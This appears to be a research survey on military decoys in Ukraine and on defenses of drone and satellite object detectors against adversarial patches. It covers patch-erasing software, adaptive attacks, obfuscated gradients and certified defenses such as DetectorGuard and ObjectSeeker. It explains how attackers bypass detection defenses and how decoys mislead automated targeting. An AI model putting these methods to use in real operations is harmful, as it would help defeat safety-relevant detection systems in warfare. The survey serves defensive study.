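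Whether a decoy is worth its price depends on how the enemy responds to it. Édouard Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, proposes two tests in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), an article for the defense site War on the Rocks. The first is whether the enemy spends more on engaging the decoy than the decoy cost, and the second is whether the decoy gives the side using it freedom of action.

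If an enemy sends a $2,000 drone at every report and 60% of dummies are reported, a $500 dummy draws an average of $1,200 worth of drones, more than its price, and passes the first test. If an operator first rejects 80% of the reported dummies, the average falls to $240 and the dummy fails that test. It may still pass the second test, because the operator has spent time on it. Dummies also protect real vehicles when weapons are scarce. An enemy with 90 drones and 270 reports that look alike, 90 of them of real vehicles, would send only about 30 drones at real vehicles.

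### Inflatable jets and mannequins in Ukraine

Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment says decoys have become more important in Ukraine because drones have made large equipment hard to hide. His remark appears in Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Telegraph. Reporters found inflatable aircraft, tanks and air defense systems for sale on Chinese and Russian websites, some of the aircraft for only a few hundred dollars. According to its own advertising, the Chinese manufacturer Gauss sells dummies that imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment, as well as inflatable hangars with a heat signature to suggest that something valuable is inside.

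The scale of Russia's purchases is uncertain. Militarnyi reports imports of at least 10 billion rubles since the full-scale invasion, 24 Канал's *120 миллионов на надувные самолеты и танки* (2026) gives at least $120 million, and Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, gives about 110 million euros. All three figures are the same customs data in different currencies. Militarnyi explains that the customs code also covers sports and tourism goods, including civilian inflatables, although Brüggmann treats the whole sum as spending on dummies. At $500 each, $120 million would buy 240,000 dummies, so much of the money probably went on more expensive models or on goods unrelated to the war. A firmer but much older figure is for 2021, when Russia spent at least 48 million rubles on inflatable decoys.

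The evidence that decoys work consists of individual cases. *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a Russian strike destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16. A dummy can therefore draw a real strike, but it is unclear from this case whether a person or software mistook it for an aircraft.

In December 2026 Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published video of a dummy Kozerog, a mobile launcher. According to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, Russian troops leave such dummies in view near real firing positions. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the source, and they may find the dummy first. In another case, Russian troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had fired and hid the working tank in a better camouflaged shelter nearby.

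A brigade can only report the dummies it has recognised, so reports like these can't show how often dummies succeed. A recognised dummy can even help the searcher, because the real weapon is often nearby.

Russian troops have also set up false firing positions with mannequins in occupied territory. УНН's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) describes them as an attempt to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision, and Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, points out that a drone could waste ammunition on them. But a mannequin can also fool a person watching through the drone's camera, so the mannequins are weak evidence about how autonomous the drones are.

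### Deceiving the software as well as the commander

Military writers have begun to treat deceiving software as a goal in itself. Maurin argues that deception should target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, not just the enemy commander. The same month, Trevithick (2026) reported in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed vehicles and aircraft in the US Army's new concept of operations.

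There is little evidence that this kind of deception works on automated systems. Maurin's own example is a fake radio call in January 2025, made to seem as if it came from a trench whose control was unclear. Two minutes later, two Russian soldiers came out to check the trench, revealing that they held it. This was a human reaction, and Maurin presents the effect on automated classifiers as hypothetical and not yet observed. Maurin also has a commercial interest in the idea, as the founder of a company that develops decoys.

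The radio call gained information as well as time, and dummies could do the same. An army usually can't submit images to an enemy's detector, but it can watch which of its dummies the enemy's drones attack. It would learn slowly this way, because it would need about a hundred dummies of each design to tell one that draws attacks 60% of the time from one that draws them 40% of the time.

The costs of flying decoys are better known, although these are meant to deceive radar on the ground, not cameras in the air. Russia sends cheap foam and wooden drones along with its armed ones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly enough to make the decoy look like an armed drone. Maurin puts their price below $10,000, compared with several hundred thousand to several million dollars for a Western interceptor missile. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones such as the Sting, which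 costs $2,500. A $10,000 decoy costs four times as much as a Sting, so the exchange now favours Ukraine even if its software cannot recognise the decoy.

### Resisting hiding and resisting decoys

A detector that withstands hiding attacks may still be easy to deceive with decoys. Let *s* be the detector's score for a place in the image and *τ* the detection threshold. The two kinds of robustness are then separate requirements:

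- Against hiding, *s* ≥ *τ* wherever there is a real vehicle, whatever the attacker has done to it.
- Against decoys, *s* < *τ* wherever there is no vehicle, whatever the attacker has put there.

A detector that gives every place a score of 1 never misses a vehicle, but it also reports vehicles where there are none. Less extreme versions of this happen in practice. In the work on ARMOR, training a detector on cars against a black background kept the cars' scores higher under attack, but the detector also began to report cars on empty ground. Training a detector to find vehicles with strange paint, partial cover or an unusual heat pattern teaches it to accept a wider range of objects as vehicles, which makes it more likely to accept a crude dummy.

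Lowering the threshold has a similar effect. Suppose camouflage lowers the vehicles' scores so that the detector in the example reports 70 of them instead of 90. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the defender can detect 90 again by lowering the threshold, but the number of reported dummies then rises from 180 to about 253, and only 26% of the reports are correct. An attacker therefore gains more by both hiding the real vehicles and displaying dummies, as the Russian crew with the damaged tank did, than by doing either alone.

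The defender could instead train the detector to recognise and reject dummies. That works as long as dummies differ visibly from real vehicles. But if the detector ignores anything with the seams and shine of an inflatable tank, the attacker can hide a real tank by giving it the same features.

Training can help a detector reject some decoys but not others. A computed pattern doesn't look like a vehicle to a person, so the image contains enough information to reject it, and a better detector could do so. If a dummy produces the same image as a real tank, no amount of training will let a detector tell the two apart from that image, so the defender needs other information.

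### Heat, movement and repeated looks

Repeated looks with the same camera help less than independent looks would, because a dummy that resembles a tank on Monday will probably still resemble one on Tuesday. If three looks were independent and the defender counted only objects reported in all three, 73 vehicles and 65 dummies would remain, and 53% of the reports would be right. At the extreme, if every look gave the same result, the defender would still have the original 90 vehicles and 180 dummies.

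Images taken at different times of day are more informative. A tank's forty tonnes of steel cool slowly after sunset, while a thin plastic skin cools quickly, so thermal images from dusk and midnight could distinguish a tank from an unheated dummy. A heater inside the dummy makes this harder, but it would have to imitate how a real engine and hull warm and cool, not just add a hot spot.

Movement can confirm that a vehicle is real, but a stationary vehicle isn't necessarily a dummy. Suppose 30% of the real vehicles move between two looks and no dummies do. The defender can then confirm 27 of the 90 reported vehicles. The remaining reports contain 63 vehicles and 180 dummies, so only 26% of them are real, down from a third. If soldiers move 10% of the dummies every night, 18 of the reported dummies will also have moved, and only 60% of the moving objects will be real. Soldiers can fake wheel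 tracks too. A dummy in an untouched field is suspicious, but a crew can drive a real truck past it to leave tracks.

Cameras that measure more than colour may be able to recognise what an object is made of. *Four-dimensional video imaging via generative deep learning and a diffuser-encoded image sensor* (2026) presents a camera that records the spectrum and polarisation of light, the latter of which depends partly on how rough a surface is. A classifier using both told artificial camouflage from real vegetation with 86% accuracy, compared with about 80% for either alone. The test had only 100 samples, so the gain was about six samples, and none were dummies. Telling a dummy's plastic film from a real vehicle's painted steel may be easier or harder than telling camouflage from leaves.

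These checks can help even when dummies imitate the features the checks measure, because each imitation makes a dummy more expensive. A budget of $150,000 buys 300 plain dummies at $500 each, but only 30 dummies with a heater and a radio transmitter at $5,000 each. Even if the detector reported 90% of the better dummies, they would add only 27 false reports to the 90 true ones, and 77% of the reports would be correct.

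## Software that finds and erases patches

A computed patch looks out of place on a vehicle or a person, whereas a dummy tank can produce the same image as a real one. Software can search each image for such a patch, paint over whatever it finds and pass the result to the detector, which needs no retraining. Zheng and colleagues tested nine programs of this kind, along with two defenses that come with proofs. For their benchmark, they used thirteen attacks and eleven detectors to compute 94 patches, then pasted each patch into 1,000 everyday photographs of people, for a total of 94,000 images.

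### Four ways to find a patch

The oldest of the nine programs, LGS, looks for places where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, on the assumption that patches are rougher than ordinary scenes. The usual attack already undermines this assumption, because the total variation term in its loss penalises such differences. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* that attackers had bypassed LGS with smoother patches by 2020. LGS originally only smoothed the suspicious areas, which does little to a patch that is already smooth, so Zheng and colleagues made it paint over those areas instead.

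A program called Jedi looks for unusual entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels in a small window are. In its simplest form,

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the share of pixels with brightness *k*. A plain grey window has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window with 256 equally common shades has 8. Jedi uses a two-dimensional version of this measure. A small network then joins the high-entropy spots into the likely shape of a patch, and the program fills that shape with colours from around it. Jedi assumes that patches are more varied than the scene. Lin and colleagues object that a complex background can have high entropy too, and that shrinking or blurring a patch lowers its entropy.

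The third approach is to train a network to find patches using images that contain them. SAC and *PatchZero* (2023) mark individual pixels, and *PatchZero* then repaints them with an average colour. NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO draw boxes around patches. All of these programs rely on new patches resembling the ones in the training set. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) similarly looks for a signature that existing patches share, much as spam filters stored fingerprints of known spam images. PAD isn't trained on patches. It uses a general-purpose model to divide the image into regions, then removes those that don't fit their surroundings.

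The fourth approach uses a generative model, which has learned to produce ordinary images and should fail on anything else. NutNet, the program by Lin and colleagues, works in five steps:

1. It cuts the image into blocks of 13 by 13 pixels.
2. A small network compresses each block and tries to reconstruct it.
3. The program measures the error between each block and its reconstruction.
4. It marks every block whose average error exceeds one threshold, and within those blocks every pixel whose own error exceeds another.
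5. It paints the marked pixels grey.

A network trained only on ordinary blocks would learn to copy any input, patches included, so NutNet's developers also trained it to turn blocks with pasted noise into meaningless output. NutNet treats whatever it reconstructs badly as a patch, so a harmless but unusual texture can also trigger it. DIFFender applies the same idea with a much larger image generator, which uses text prompts to locate the patch and repaint the area.

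### Average and worst results

The table shows how well the detectors found people when each program processed the images first. The worst result is the lowest AP for any pairing of attack and detector in the main comparison.

| Program | Mean AP with patches | Worst AP with patches | Mean AP without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
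| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |

The ninth program, Zmask, looks for unusually strong activity inside the detector's own network. Its mean was 56.71 and its worst result 6.43.

Three programs have almost the same mean, but their worst results are up to 15 points apart. An attacker who can try several patches will use the one that works best, so the worst result is more informative than the mean. But it still depends on which attacks the testers include. In a separate test of patch shapes, the pattern by Wu and colleagues reduced AP with SAC to 4.17, far below the 20.62 in the table. AP with NutNet was 64.14 against the same pattern.

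The benefit also depends on the detector. With no defense, YOLOv7 kept an AP of 65.14 under attack. NutNet lowered this slightly, to 63.66, while NAPGuard raised it to 77.74. NutNet sometimes mistakes background for a patch, and on a detector that already resists most patches, these mistakes can lower AP more than erasing real patches raises it.

PAD needs about 30 seconds per image. At that speed, a satellite image cut into 400 tiles would take more than three hours, and a drone filming at 30 frames per second would record 900 frames while PAD processed one. *AntiStyler*, a newer defense, masks pixels that have a "random" style and needs no training. It was designed to avoid both slow processing and lower accuracy on ordinary images.

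### What erasing cannot restore

An erased patch still covers part of the object. Lin and colleagues measured this limit by replacing computed patches with plain grey ones of the same size, which is what a perfect version of NutNet would produce. They used YOLOv2 as the detector, which had an AP of 84.7 on people without patches.

| Patch height relative to the diagonal of the person's box | Computed patch | Computed patch, with NutNet | Plain grey patch |
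|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32.7 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 34.4 | 33.4 |

At every patch size, NutNet came within a few points of the AP that perfect erasing would give. But with the largest patch, even perfect erasing would give an AP of only about 33. An attacker can therefore weaken any eraser by making the patch bigger, as long as the object has room for it. Filling the hole with black or with surrounding colours made little difference in the benchmark, because neither restores what the patch covered.

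A program can also find the patch accurately and still leave the person undetected. Zheng and colleagues scored patch-finding by overlap, which is the area that the program's mask and the real patch share, divided by the area they cover together. NAPGuard had by far the best overlap, while NutNet's was only average, yet fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet than against any other program. Against patches from an attack called T-SEA, three programs had similar overlap but very different results:

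| Program | Overlap with the patch | AP on people |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21% | 48.79 |
| NutNet | 18% | 68.03 |
| PAD | 24% | 73.55 |

A program can score lower on overlap and still protect the detector better. Suppose a patch covers 1,000 pixels. One program erases 700 of them and nothing else, for an overlap of 70%, but the remaining 300 pixels of the pattern may still work. Another erases the whole patch and 3,000 pixels of wall behind the person. Its overlap is only 25%, but none of the pattern remains and the detector loses little useful information. PAD tends to erase too much, and SAC too little.

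Erasing pixels outside the patch is harmless only if they show background. Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and took 540 phone pictures of them from 3 to 9 metres away. Many of the other programs did better than PAD in this test, because PAD often mistook the person for a patch and erased them.

The same programs can remove patterns computed to create false detections. On YOLOv2, such patterns gave a false "person" class an AP of 35.43, which PAD and NutNet both reduced to zero. Adversarial YOLO left it at 35.13 because it also classified the patches as people.

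### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Some attackers restrict their search to images from a generator, so that the patch looks like something familiar, such as a picture of a dog. The programs improved detection much less against these patches:

| Attack | AP, no defense | Gain with SAC | Gain with NAPGuard | Gain with PAD | Gain with NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA, garish | 36.57 | 12.22 | 42.64 | 36.98 | 31.46 |
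| AdvPatch, garish | 33.89 | 18.48 | 40.47 | 34.47 | 38.43 |
| GNAP, natural-looking | 73.48 | −0.01 | 7.78 | 9.67 | 7.02 |
| DM-NAP, natural-looking | 71.23 | 0.19 | 2.78 | 13.36 | 10.09 |

One earlier explanation was that garish patches are easy to find because they contain more fine detail. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between garish and natural-looking patches. They then used a neural network to measure how similar the patches are. Most garish patches were fairly similar to one another, while the natural-looking ones differed both from them and from each other. A program trained on garish patches is therefore unlikely to flag a patch that looks like a dog.

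Retraining supports this explanation. Training NAPGuard on the benchmark's images, which include natural-looking patches, raised its result against DM-NAP from 71.37 to 85.71. Some of the benefit carried over to attacks left out of training. SAC's result against the pattern by Wu and colleagues rose from 4.17 to 71.29, but Adversarial YOLO's rose only from 18.29 to 22.36.

The small gains make natural-looking patches seem more dangerous than they are. Both natural-looking attacks were weaker than the garish ones to begin with, so the programs had less to recover. With NutNet, detectors had an AP of about 81 against both, compared with 68 against T-SEA. A natural-looking patch would be a serious problem if it were as strong as a garish one.

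### Attacks that account for the software

The attackers in all these tests knew the detector but ignored the program in front of it. An adaptive attacker includes the program in the calculation. If *G* is the program that erases patches and *D* the detector, the attacker looks for

*p*\* = arg min E[ *L*( *D*( *G*( *A*(*p*, *x*, *t*) ) ) ) ]

This is the calculation used for the satellite patches, with one extra step, *G*. The attacker now judges each small colour change by its effect after the erasing step. A change that strengthens the pattern but causes the program to erase it no longer lowers the loss.

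Erasing is hard to include in the attacker's calculation, because a pixel is either erased or not. Suppose NutNet erases a block when its error exceeds 0.10. If a change of colour lowers the error from 0.12 to 0.119, NutNet still erases the block and the detector's output stays the same, so the attacker can't tell from the output that the change brought the error closer to the threshold.

Lin and colleagues avoided the erasing step when they attacked NutNet. They added the reconstruction error to the usual loss:

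*L*(detector) + α · (reconstruction error)

The factor α sets how much the attacker cares about getting past NutNet. The table shows AP on people, with and without NutNet.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv2 with NutNet | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 with NutNet | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4 with NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.0 | 78.0 | 20.6 | 83.7 | 41.7 | 82.9 |
| Adaptive, α below 1 | 52.0 | 78.6 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 45.6 | 85.2 |
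| Adaptive, α above 1 | 78.0 | 79.6 | 63.0 | 80.5 | 66.0 | 84.9 |

The adaptive attack succeeded only on YOLOv3, where it lowered AP from 83.7 to 76.9. With a large α, the patches got past NutNet more often but were much weaker against the detector. Lin and colleagues found that the two goals conflicted throughout the calculation, because changes that helped against the detector tended to increase the reconstruction error.

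That conflict is a reasonable argument for NutNet, but the test was weak. On YOLOv2 and YOLOv4, the adaptive patches did slightly worse against NutNet than the ordinary patch. An attacker who knows the defense can still use the ordinary patch, so a thorough search should do at least as well. The loss also kept reducing the error after it had fallen below NutNet's threshold, which needlessly weakened the pattern. A better attack would stop reducing the error at the threshold, or give up some blocks to keep a strong pattern in the others.

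Lin and colleagues used a similar attack on SAC with YOLOv3 and reported an AP of 43.7, compared with only 45.6 against an ordinary patch. They conclude that SAC is not robust enough, but nearly all of its weakness was present before the attacker adapted.

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on all nine programs. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they reused attacks that the programs' developers had designed. For NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO, they added each program's output to the loss, and for LGS they required a smoother patch. They found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the existing defenses. SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD was barely affected.

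Adaptive attacks on Jedi and Zmask also gained little. Zheng and colleagues explain that a patch is weaker if it has low entropy or causes less activity inside the detector. But both programs had some of the lowest averages before anyone adapted to them, so a small further drop doesn't make them better defenses than a program that starts much higher and drops more.

### Hidden gradients

PAD's result needs more caution because Zheng and colleagues could only attack it indirectly. Their attack relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would alter the score. They could not compute gradients through PAD, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings instead. They attribute PAD's robustness to the complexity of its model, which makes the attack hard to optimise, and give a similar reason for DIFFender, which includes random steps. Both defenses may only have made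 effective patches harder to find, without making them rarer.

This has happened before, with defenses for software that classifies whole images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe defensive distillation, a training method that cut the success of one attack from 95% to under 0.5% by shrinking the gradients by a factor of about 10³⁰. A simple model shows how this can happen. Many networks end by converting a raw score *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), whose slope is about e^(−*z*) for large *z*. At a raw score of 69, the slope is roughly 10⁻³⁰, and a computer may round it to zero. But the raw score still responds to changes in the image, so an attacker can target it instead. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2017 with attacks that avoided the vanishing slopes.

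The same year, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner studied ten methods for detecting manipulated images, a task similar to what the programs here do. They got past all ten by writing new loss functions that took each method into account.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the general problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and showed how to get around it. If a defense contains an abrupt step, the attacker can replace it with a smooth curve while computing the patch. For NutNet, that would mean treating a block with an error just above the threshold as partly erased. If a defense is random, the attacker can average over many runs, as the TNO group did with random rotations. An attacker can also compute the patch on a different model or search without gradients. If either method works better than an attack that uses the defended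 detector's gradients, the defense is probably obscuring those gradients.

By 2020 many developers were testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke a range of defenses that had passed such tests, and they argue that each defense should be tested with an attack designed for its particular weak point. For five of the nine programs, the benchmark reused attacks that the programs' own developers had designed, which by that standard is only a first test.

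None of this proves that someone could break PAD, and its complexity would slow an attacker down. The TNO group's calculation ran through 2,200 training tiles 200 times. Adding PAD to that calculation, at 30 seconds per image, would take about 150 days on one computer, not counting the time to compute gradients. An attacker with enough money and skill could shorten this by using many computers, fewer images or a faster imitation of PAD.

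### Small objects seen from above

The limit on erasing applies to vehicles as well as people. In the TNO study, small squares of noise barely lowered AP on aircraft, while large ones roughly halved it. If a flat fill lowers AP about as much as noise does, perfect erasing could recover nearly all the AP lost to the small computed patch, but only about half of that lost to the large one. Erasing would help even less against a vehicle covered in a computed pattern, because it would erase the vehicle too. *PBCAT* (2025) criticizes most defenses more broadly for targeting only patches, the simplest kind of physical attack.

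The benchmark's scores are less likely to carry over to aerial images, because the people and patches in its images are large. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested NAPGuard and PAD on road images, where pedestrians are often small. NAPGuard's average precision in finding patches was 99.46 on INRIA, a set of photographs of people that the benchmark also uses, but only 42.92 to 58.15 on four sets of road images. PAD often missed the patch or covered only a small part of it, and sometimes erased buildings instead. On two of the four road sets, the attack succeeded more often with PAD than without it.

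The study attributes the good results on INRIA to training on those images. That may explain NAPGuard's results but not those of PAD, which needs no training, so the patches' small size probably matters too. The test can't separate the effect of small patches from that of unfamiliar scenes, and an aerial detector would face both.

NutNet may miss small patches in aerial images because its blocks are too large. Lin and colleagues made them 13 pixels wide because effective patches in earlier attacks were at least about a thirtieth as tall as the image. At half a metre per pixel, TNO's small patch on an airliner would be about 7 pixels wide. It would fill less than a third of one block, or about 8% of each if it lay across the corner of four. The rest of the block would be ordinary aircraft or tarmac, which lowers the average error and may keep it under the threshold. Smaller blocks would help,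 but Lin and colleagues warn that they cause more false alarms. False alarms also do more harm in aerial images, because a car at that resolution is only nine pixels long and erasing a single block could remove it entirely.

Programs that erase an upright box around a patch remove more of the surrounding image when the patch is rotated. A square patch turned by 45 degrees fills only half of its box, so erasing the box removes as much of the vehicle or its surroundings as of the patch. A search for high entropy might also erase parts of a jet parked on plain concrete, because the jet can be the most varied thing in the picture.

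*PatchZero* provides some evidence from overhead images. It performed well on RESISC45, a collection of aerial scenes, but the task was to name the whole scene, not to find small objects in it. A test closer to aerial detection would use small vehicles and attacks that account for the defense. *ARMOR* (2026) tested its own defense this way on cars seen from above.

A defender searching for vehicles could flag patches instead of erasing them. A patch on an airfield is a reason to look closer, so the software could send its location to the operator along with the detector's boxes. The operator would then see the aircraft under the patch even if the detector missed it. An attacker could respond by scattering printed sheets over empty ground, and each one would take up the operator's time, as dummies do.

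## Defenses with a mathematical certificate

PAD's good result against adaptive attacks may only mean that nobody has found the right patch yet. A certified defense removes this doubt for some inputs, because it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can succeed on them, whatever the attacker knows. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that simple white-box attacks broke most defenses that clean up an image before the model processes it. They then developed the first certified defense against patches, which protected classifiers.

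A certificate for a detector covers one object at a time. Let *x* be the image, *b* the object's true box, and *A*(*x*) the set of all images the attacker could produce from *x*. The object counts as certified if

for every *x*′ in *A*(*x*), the output contains a box *b*′ with |*b* ∩ *b*′| / |*b*| > *T*

Here |*b*| is the area of the box and *T* is the share of the object that the reported box has to exceed. For patches, *A*(*x*) contains every image that differs from *x* only inside the patch. Even a patch of 32 by 32 pixels can have about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different contents, which is too many to test, so the proof has to cover all of them at once.

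### Noise and medians

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presented an early certificate for detectors, which covered faint changes spread over the whole image. It adapted randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the median of each box coordinate. The median is much less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme values.

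Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has size ε, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The median for the altered image then lies between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the values for the original image, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the detector gives similar boxes for most noisy copies, the two percentiles are close together and the attacker can't move the box far.

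This doesn't work for patches, because they change a few pixels by a lot. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a 32-by-32-pixel patch that changes every colour value by 0.5 has a size of about 28. Noise with that standard deviation would make the image unrecognisable. Even with much weaker noise, smoothing lowers AP on ordinary COCO images by more than ten points, according to *DetectorGuard*.

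### Evidence of an object without a box

DetectorGuard, which two Princeton researchers presented in 2021, was the first certified defense for detectors against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that makes a rough map of where objects seem to be. If the map shows an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

The proof depends on how little of the map a patch can influence. Each point on the map is computed from a 33-by-33-pixel region of the image, and neighbouring regions are offset by 8 pixels. A patch *p* pixels wide can therefore affect at most (*p* + 33 − 1)/8 points in each direction, rounded up. For a 32-pixel patch, that is 8 by 8, or 64 of the map's 2,304 points. The system also replaces negative evidence with zero, so an attacker can at most erase the evidence at those 64 points.

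To certify an object, a program takes a test image without a patch. For each possible patch position, it sets the points the patch would affect to zero and checks whether a large enough cluster of evidence remains on the object. If one remains for every position, an attacker can't prevent the detector from drawing a box around the object without triggering an alert.

The second network often misses objects, but this doesn't lower ordinary performance much, because the system keeps the detector's boxes even where the map is empty. With YOLOv4, AP fell by less than one point. The system raised false alerts on 4.0% of images from VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and on 1.6% of COCO images. At those rates, a satellite image cut into 400 tiles would produce 6 to 16 false alerts. An alert is also useful only if someone can respond to it, which may not be possible on a drone in its final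 dive.

### Detecting objects in half an image

ObjectSeeker doesn't need alerts. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, run an ordinary detector on many copies of the image, each with one part blacked out:

1. The program draws *k* evenly spaced vertical lines and *k* horizontal ones across the image.
2. For each line it makes two copies, blacking out everything on one side in the first and everything on the other side in the second.
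3. It runs the detector on all 4*k* masked copies and once on the whole image.
4. It discards a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the whole image, since both probably show the same object.
5. It merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and reports them together with the boxes from the whole image.

With the standard setting of *k* = 30, this takes 121 detector runs instead of one. The program doesn't need to know the patch's location or size, because some of the masks will cover it completely, and an attacker can't influence the detector's output on those masked copies.

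### One truck and one patch

Suppose an image is 620 pixels square, so the 30 lines in each direction are 20 pixels apart. A truck occupies a box 200 pixels wide and 100 high, from *x* = 200 to *x* = 400. Someone puts a patch 60 pixels square, just under 1% of the image, near the right end of the truck, from *x* = 330 to *x* = 390.

One copy blacks out everything to the right of *x* = 320, which removes the patch and leaves 60% of the truck. Suppose the detector finds this part and draws a box from *x* = 190 to *x* = 320. The box covers 13,000 pixels, 12,000 of them on the truck. The attacker might still get rid of it in one of two ways:

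- They can hide the truck in the whole image. Then there is nothing to make the program discard the good box. The program may merge it with others, but merging only makes it larger, so the output covers at least 60% of the truck.
- They can create a false box in the whole image so that the program discards the good one. The false box then has to cover more than 60% of the good box, or 7,800 pixels. At most 1,000 of those can lie off the truck, so the false box itself covers more than 6,800 pixels of the truck, or 34%.

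In general, if *m* is the box from the masked copy, *b* the true box and τ the discarding threshold of 0.6, the output always contains a box that covers more than

( τ|*m*| − |*m* outside *b*| ) / |*b*|

of the object, provided this number is positive. Even a perfect masked box gives a bound of only 60%.

So far this covers one patch position. If the patch is in the middle of the truck, from *x* = 270 to *x* = 330, the best masks leave only 30% of the truck visible, on one side or the other. If the detector recognises either piece and draws an exact box around it, the bound is 18%. If it recognises neither, the proof fails for this position, and the truck is uncertified even if every other position passes. An uncertified truck may still be hard to hide, because a failed proof doesn't mean that a working patch exists.

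### How many objects qualify

Xiang and colleagues compared the two systems using the same detector, YOLOR, and a square patch covering 1% of the image. The table shows the percentage of objects certified when any overlap with the object counts (*T* = 0) and the class of the box doesn't matter. KITTI is a collection of road scenes with vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

| Patch position | VOC, DetectorGuard | VOC, ObjectSeeker | COCO, DetectorGuard | COCO, ObjectSeeker | KITTI, DetectorGuard | KITTI, ObjectSeeker |
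|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7 | 61.9 | 13.7 | 44.6 | 24.2 | 82.6 |
| Close to the object | 25.1 | 49.8 | 8.0 | 31.8 | 8.3 | 49.0 |
| On the object | 12.0 | 21.5 | 3.0 | 18.1 | 0.7 | 10.3 |

ObjectSeeker certified more objects throughout, and its AP on ordinary images was at most 1.1 points below the undefended detector's. But most camouflage sits on the object, and against patches placed there, ObjectSeeker certified only a tenth of the objects in road scenes. It can also certify the class of the box, but this lowers the share of VOC objects certified against such patches from 21.5% to 18.0%.

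The requirement that a box touch the object is lenient. A box around the entire image would meet it without showing an operator where to look. The 18.0% fell to about 4% when Xiang and colleagues averaged over stricter values of *T*. They also built a second version that certifies a reasonably tight box, but only for patches far from the object, and it certified 48.3% of VOC objects.

The certified share falls as a patch on the object gets larger, but it hardly changes with the size of a patch elsewhere. The patch's shape has little effect. For rectangles of the same area, from long and flat to tall and narrow, the certified share for patches on VOC objects stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%.

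The masked copies are independent, so several processors can share the work. With ten lines in each direction, or 41 runs, one graphics card took 771 milliseconds per image and eight cards took 117. Halving the image's width and height cut the time on eight cards to 40 milliseconds, fast enough for 25 frames per second, with little loss of certified objects. However, a small drone is unlikely to carry eight graphics cards. DetectorGuard certified more objects when computation was limited to less than about 20 times that of the plain detector.

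### What the proof leaves out

For 21.5% of VOC objects, the proof guarantees that ObjectSeeker will still report a box that touches the object if someone replaces one square of up to 1% of the image, anywhere and with any colours. Printing and lighting don't weaken this guarantee, because the proof covers every possible colour inside the square.

The certificate holds only if the rest of the image stays the same. The certification program also needs the object's true bounding box and the image without the patch. A defender in the field has neither, so they know what share of test objects had certificates but not whether the truck in front of the camera would have one. If the trucks or terrain differ from those in the test images, that share may differ too.

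Two patches are much harder to certify against than one. When Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker against two patches of 0.5% each, using pairs of masks, it certified 5.1% of objects with patches on them, although the total patch area was the same as before. That figure is probably too high, because they checked only one in 2,500 combinations of positions, and a full certificate has to hold for all of them. The one-patch proof also doesn't cover the three paper strips that Du and colleagues laid around a parked car.

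Masking can't defend against paint that covers a whole vehicle, and neither can programs that erase patches. The proof would apply to a single cold panel in a thermal image, but Zhu and colleagues' coat had 36 separate squares. Thermal cameras also stretch contrast, so even one very cold panel could change pixels far away from it, which the proof assumes doesn't happen.

Neither certificate limits false detections. ObjectSeeker may make them more likely, because a decoy that fools the detector in just one of 121 runs can appear in the output. *DetectorGuard* suggests checking every reported box with a second classifier, but this is an empirical defense.

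### Cars nine pixels long

The main tests of both systems used everyday photographs and road scenes. The small objects in overhead images are harder to certify because a patch can cover them completely. Even in COCO, nearly half of the objects are smaller than the 1% patch.

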